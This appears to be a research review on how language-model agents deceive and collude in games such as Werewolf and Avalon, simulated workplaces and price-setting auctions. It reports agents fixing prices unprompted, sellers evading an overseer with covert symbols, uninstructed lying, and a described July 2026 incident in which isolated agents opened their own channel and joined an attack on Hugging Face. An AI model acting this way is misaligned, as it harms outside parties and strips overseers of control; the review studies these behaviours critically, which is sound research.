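*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) tested agents as allies of people in Avalon. Each good team had three copies of an agent and one person, and two people played the hidden opponents. The participants didn't know that any of the players were AI. One agent was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The other, GRAIL, used a language model for conversation and a separate probability model to track who was probably on the hidden side.

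In games with people, teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (p = 0.054). Participants also rated GRAIL's suggestions as more helpful than those of the human players on the good side. GRAIL had also done better than o4-mini in games between models, where their teams won 75% and 40% on average. Xu and colleagues' trained Werewolf agent likewise kept its lead over the untrained model when it played with people.

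These are only two cases, and GRAIL had an unusual advantage because its probability model was trained on over 100,000 games from Avalon websites, presumably played by people. An agent trained only on games played by other models might not adapt as well to human players.

GRAIL's estimates of who was on the hidden side were less certain when its opponents were people. Rahimirad and colleagues infer that people deceive better than models, while Kao and colleagues concluded the opposite. But human play may simply have been harder for GRAIL to predict, and its human opponents were novices, who may lie less than experienced players.

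Games between models can help researchers choose which agents to test with people, but they can't replace games between people. Human Mafia players say far less than GPT-4o does, and the people in Cooperate to Compete struck fewer deals than the models did. A researcher who used models to estimate how often human groups form alliances or catch liars could be badly wrong without any sign of it in the model games.

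Even less is known about whether models treat human teammates as they treat each other. Models may well be able to tell the two apart, since a simple classifier separated the agent's messages from people's almost perfectly in the games of Eckhaus and colleagues. But none of these studies reports whether models suspect or abandon a person more readily than another model. Researchers could begin to answer this using the games with one person and seven models, by comparing how often the models voted against a human villager and against a model in the same role.

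## Coordination and collusion outside the games

Under the rules of Werewolf, the werewolves are one team and are supposed to deceive everyone else. Agents doing ordinary work rarely get such instructions. They usually share a goal with their whole group or each pursue their own, so a conspiracy has to start another way.

### A secret channel inside a cooperative team

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents with one shared goal. In one of their three simulated workplaces, six agents divide up software tasks. They first discuss who should do what, and then each claims a task or skips. The group earns points for each task claimed, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for effort and when two agents claim the same task.

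One way to detect collusion is to compare the group's score with the best it could have achieved:

$$\text{loss to the group}=F(x^*)-F(x),$$

where $x$ is the set of choices the agents made, $x^*$ is the best possible set, and $F$ is the group's score. If the best division of tasks is worth 60 points and the agents' own division is worth 51, the loss is 9.

A badly organised team loses points too, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the suspected colluders' average regret. If each outsider could have gained 4 more points and each colluder 1, the advantage is 3. This measure may miss some harm, because an outsider can have little regret when the colluders have already taken all the good tasks.

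A judge model, GPT-5.4, also reads the messages and rates them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion). A rating of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. On 36 transcripts, the judge agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater did.

In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a channel that only they could read, without suggesting what to use it for. In a second version, they also told the two agents that they were a secret coalition and should maximise their joint reward. The researchers compared both versions with games that had no secret channel.

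| Change compared with no secret channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The gains by the 11 models in the first row are weak evidence of collusion, because at least 11 of 19 models would show a gain about one time in three even if the channel made no difference. The average gain in advantage was 0.31 points, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The average judge rating rose more reliably, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71), so there is stronger evidence that the channel changed what agents said than that it changed what they did.

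Even the change in ratings may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" The pair could also talk more than the other agents could. Giving two agents an extra channel that everyone could read would separate the effect of secrecy from that of more discussion.

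GPT-4.1 mini gained a significant advantage from the channel in 50 paired runs. But Nakamura and colleagues chose it for the longer test because its gain had looked large in the first ten runs, which are apparently included in the 50.

When instructed to collude, most models did so in both words and actions. Some colluded only "on paper": they planned to help each other but then chose tasks that gave them no advantage. Across the 19 models, the judge's ratings and the coalition advantage were barely correlated (r = −0.14, p = 0.56), so one could not have told from the messages alone which models gained most.

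The success of collusion also depended heavily on which agents took part. In the simulated hospital, coalitions told to collude usually achieved their aims when they included the agent in charge of shared supplies, but often failed when they consisted of ordinary departments. Fauchard and colleagues found a similar pattern in Werewolf, where a hostile Seer could do more damage than a hostile villager.

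### Sellers who agree on a price

Agents in *COLOSSEUM* have little reason to form a coalition unless researchers give them one, whereas sellers in a market can raise their profits by agreeing not to undercut each other. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a report on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. In each of eight rounds, sellers name a price and buyers make a bid without seeing the other current offers. A matched buyer and seller trade at the midpoint of their two prices. Agents can message each other, and the only goal in their prompts is to maximise their own profit.

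Sellers often proposed minimum prices and sometimes took turns winning the best trades. Another model, o3, rated their conduct for illegality on a scale from 0 to 10. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%, GPT-4o in 23% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%.

The quoted messages leave little doubt that these models tried to fix prices without being told to, but the percentages are much less certain. o3, one of the models tested, produced all the scores, and the report mentions no human check. The report also doesn't give the number of games or compare prices with and without chat, so it can't show how much the sellers gained. The prompt may have encouraged the models to ignore the law, because it described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system.

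There seems to be no published version of this experiment. The closest study, by a different team, is *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). Over 30 rounds, five sellers who value each lot of metal at $80 trade with five buyers who value it at $100. The competitive price is $90. Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with seller chat and ten without, then tested seller chat with either an overseer or a message from a chief executive threatening to decommission sellers that didn't maintain healthy margins.

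| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No seller chat | $87.71 | $613 |
| Seller chat | $90.52 | $451 |
| Chat and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Chat and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Chat, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could chat coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they didn't clearly earn more. The profit figures imply roughly 43 trades per session with chat and 80 without, so the higher prices probably lost them many sales. These totals don't show collusion under the payoff definition. As in *COLOSSEUM*, there is better evidence that the agents talked about cooperating than that they benefited from it.

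The overseer lowered prices, except when sellers were also under pressure to make money. When the overseer caught sellers colluding, the program limited their messages to five characters. Some then sent symbols such as a downward arrow to keep coordinating.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had already found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 colluded without being told to, and that seemingly harmless changes in wording could increase the collusion. The LessWrong report leaves open whether an explicit ban would stop collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning in the prompt reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's excess prices but didn't eliminate them. Charging agents for expected damages worked better, and adding another active competitor worked best.

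Price fixing also doesn't depend on sellers being copies of one model. In one game in the LessWrong report, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each proposed prices to the other sellers. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, mixed groups of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned about as much as groups of GPT-4.1 alone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes how a difference in model size can help sellers collude, with a larger model keeping the price up and a smaller one following it.

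### A real incident, and how it compares with Werewolf

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that most of the activity came from one internal model. The investigators had six days on site and worked mainly with records from one week.

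| | Werewolf | *COLOSSEUM* | Auctions | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the group its goal? | the rules | the task gave everyone one goal; in some runs, researchers gave two agents another | each seller had its own profit goal; the sellers proposed the cartels | the agents, each of which had a separate task |
| Was deception invited? | yes | only in some runs | no | no |
| Was there a private channel? | depends on the harness | yes | yes, in most runs | no, the agents created one |
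| What was at stake? | winning a game | points in a simulation | simulated profit | a real company's systems |
| Copies of one model? | often | mostly | sometimes | mostly |

The July incident was alarming because the agents formed a group that nobody had assigned, communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and acted against a real target. Werewolf resembles the incident most in having many copies of one model, but its werewolves never have to decide whether to do any of these things. Liar's Bar is a closer comparison because its players choose whether to accept a secret partner.

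Greenblatt describes agents that gave up their own runs to obtain information for the others. Alex made a similar sacrifice in Blood on the Clocktower, but the rules of his game rewarded his team for it, whereas the agents in July formed their shared goal themselves.

### Prediction or obedience

One argument for expecting games to predict behaviour elsewhere is that models can deceive without being given a deceptive role. In *Four Bridges*, four agents each choose one of four rooms. Entering one room loses an agent a point, while the others contain food that is worth more to an agent who doesn't have to share it. One agent knows which room is bad, and nobody tells that agent to lie. Eight frontier models acted deceptively in 73% of runs overall, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

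That count includes staying silent, which is what Grok 4.6 usually did. Claude Opus 5, however, proposed the bad room to another agent in 90% of its runs. Being assigned the role of liar can't explain this result, but *Four Bridges* is still a game with points.

*Four Bridges* also describes earlier work that links game and non-game behaviour more directly. Researchers adjusted a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which reduced lying by impostors in Among Us and raised scores on an honesty test that is not a game. Lying in the two settings may therefore share some internal basis, but this result doesn't show that the models that lie most in games also lie most elsewhere.

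One argument that models deceive and collude out of obedience is that instructions strongly affect the results. Milkowski and Weninger describe the deception in their Among Us games as conditioned on the player's role. In *COLOSSEUM*, a secret channel did not reliably increase a pair's advantage until researchers also told the pair to favour itself. Even the uninstructed deception in *Four Bridges* depended on the situation, falling sharply in six of the eight models when all agents learned that one of them knew which room was bad. On this view, a model's lies as a werewolf show that it can follow the rules of a game, but they are little evidence of what it would do without those rules.

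Obedience to a role can't explain the collusion in the auctions, because nobody assigned the sellers to a cartel. Obedience to a goal may explain it, since the sellers had to maximise profit and fixing prices looked like a way to do it. Game Arena similarly tells models to put their team's victory first. If models pursue whatever goal they receive by whatever means seem to help, obedience could produce collusion in a market as easily as in a game. Whether deception or secret cooperation serves the goal would then matter more than whether the prompt mentions deception.

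A model that lies readily as a werewolf may still not look for secret allies. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) used an automated system to alter or invent games that would bring out particular behaviours. Five recent models, told only to play to win, attempted deception in 55% of episodes designed for it, but covert coordination in only 13% of episodes designed for that (95% interval 5% to 23%). In most of the coordination scenarios, they never attempted it. The two rates also depend on how well the system built each kind of scenario, so the gap may not be purely a difference in willingness.

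No published study seems to have tested, across a range of models, whether those that collude most in hidden-team games also collude most outside games. The closest evidence is about deception. For example, He et al. found that a model trained on games became more evasive as an assistant, but not less truthful overall.

A rough comparison across studies gives no reason to assume that a model that colludes in one setting will also collude in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every secret tool labelled unfair in Liar's Bar, but the judge in *COLOSSEUM* rated its messages as more collusive when it had a secret channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the tools in Liar's Bar, but a secret channel didn't change its rating in *COLOSSEUM*. The wording could explain both differences, since nobody described the *COLOSSEUM* channel as unfair.

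A proper test would use similar wording in both settings and measure how often models seek or accept secret cooperation, not how often they win. Otherwise, a stronger model could score higher in both settings just because it is better at carrying out plans. The test would also need many models. To be statistically significant, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 with eight models, as in *Four Bridges*, or about 0.46 with 19, as in *COLOSSEUM*, so even 19 models could easily be too few to detect a modest correlation.
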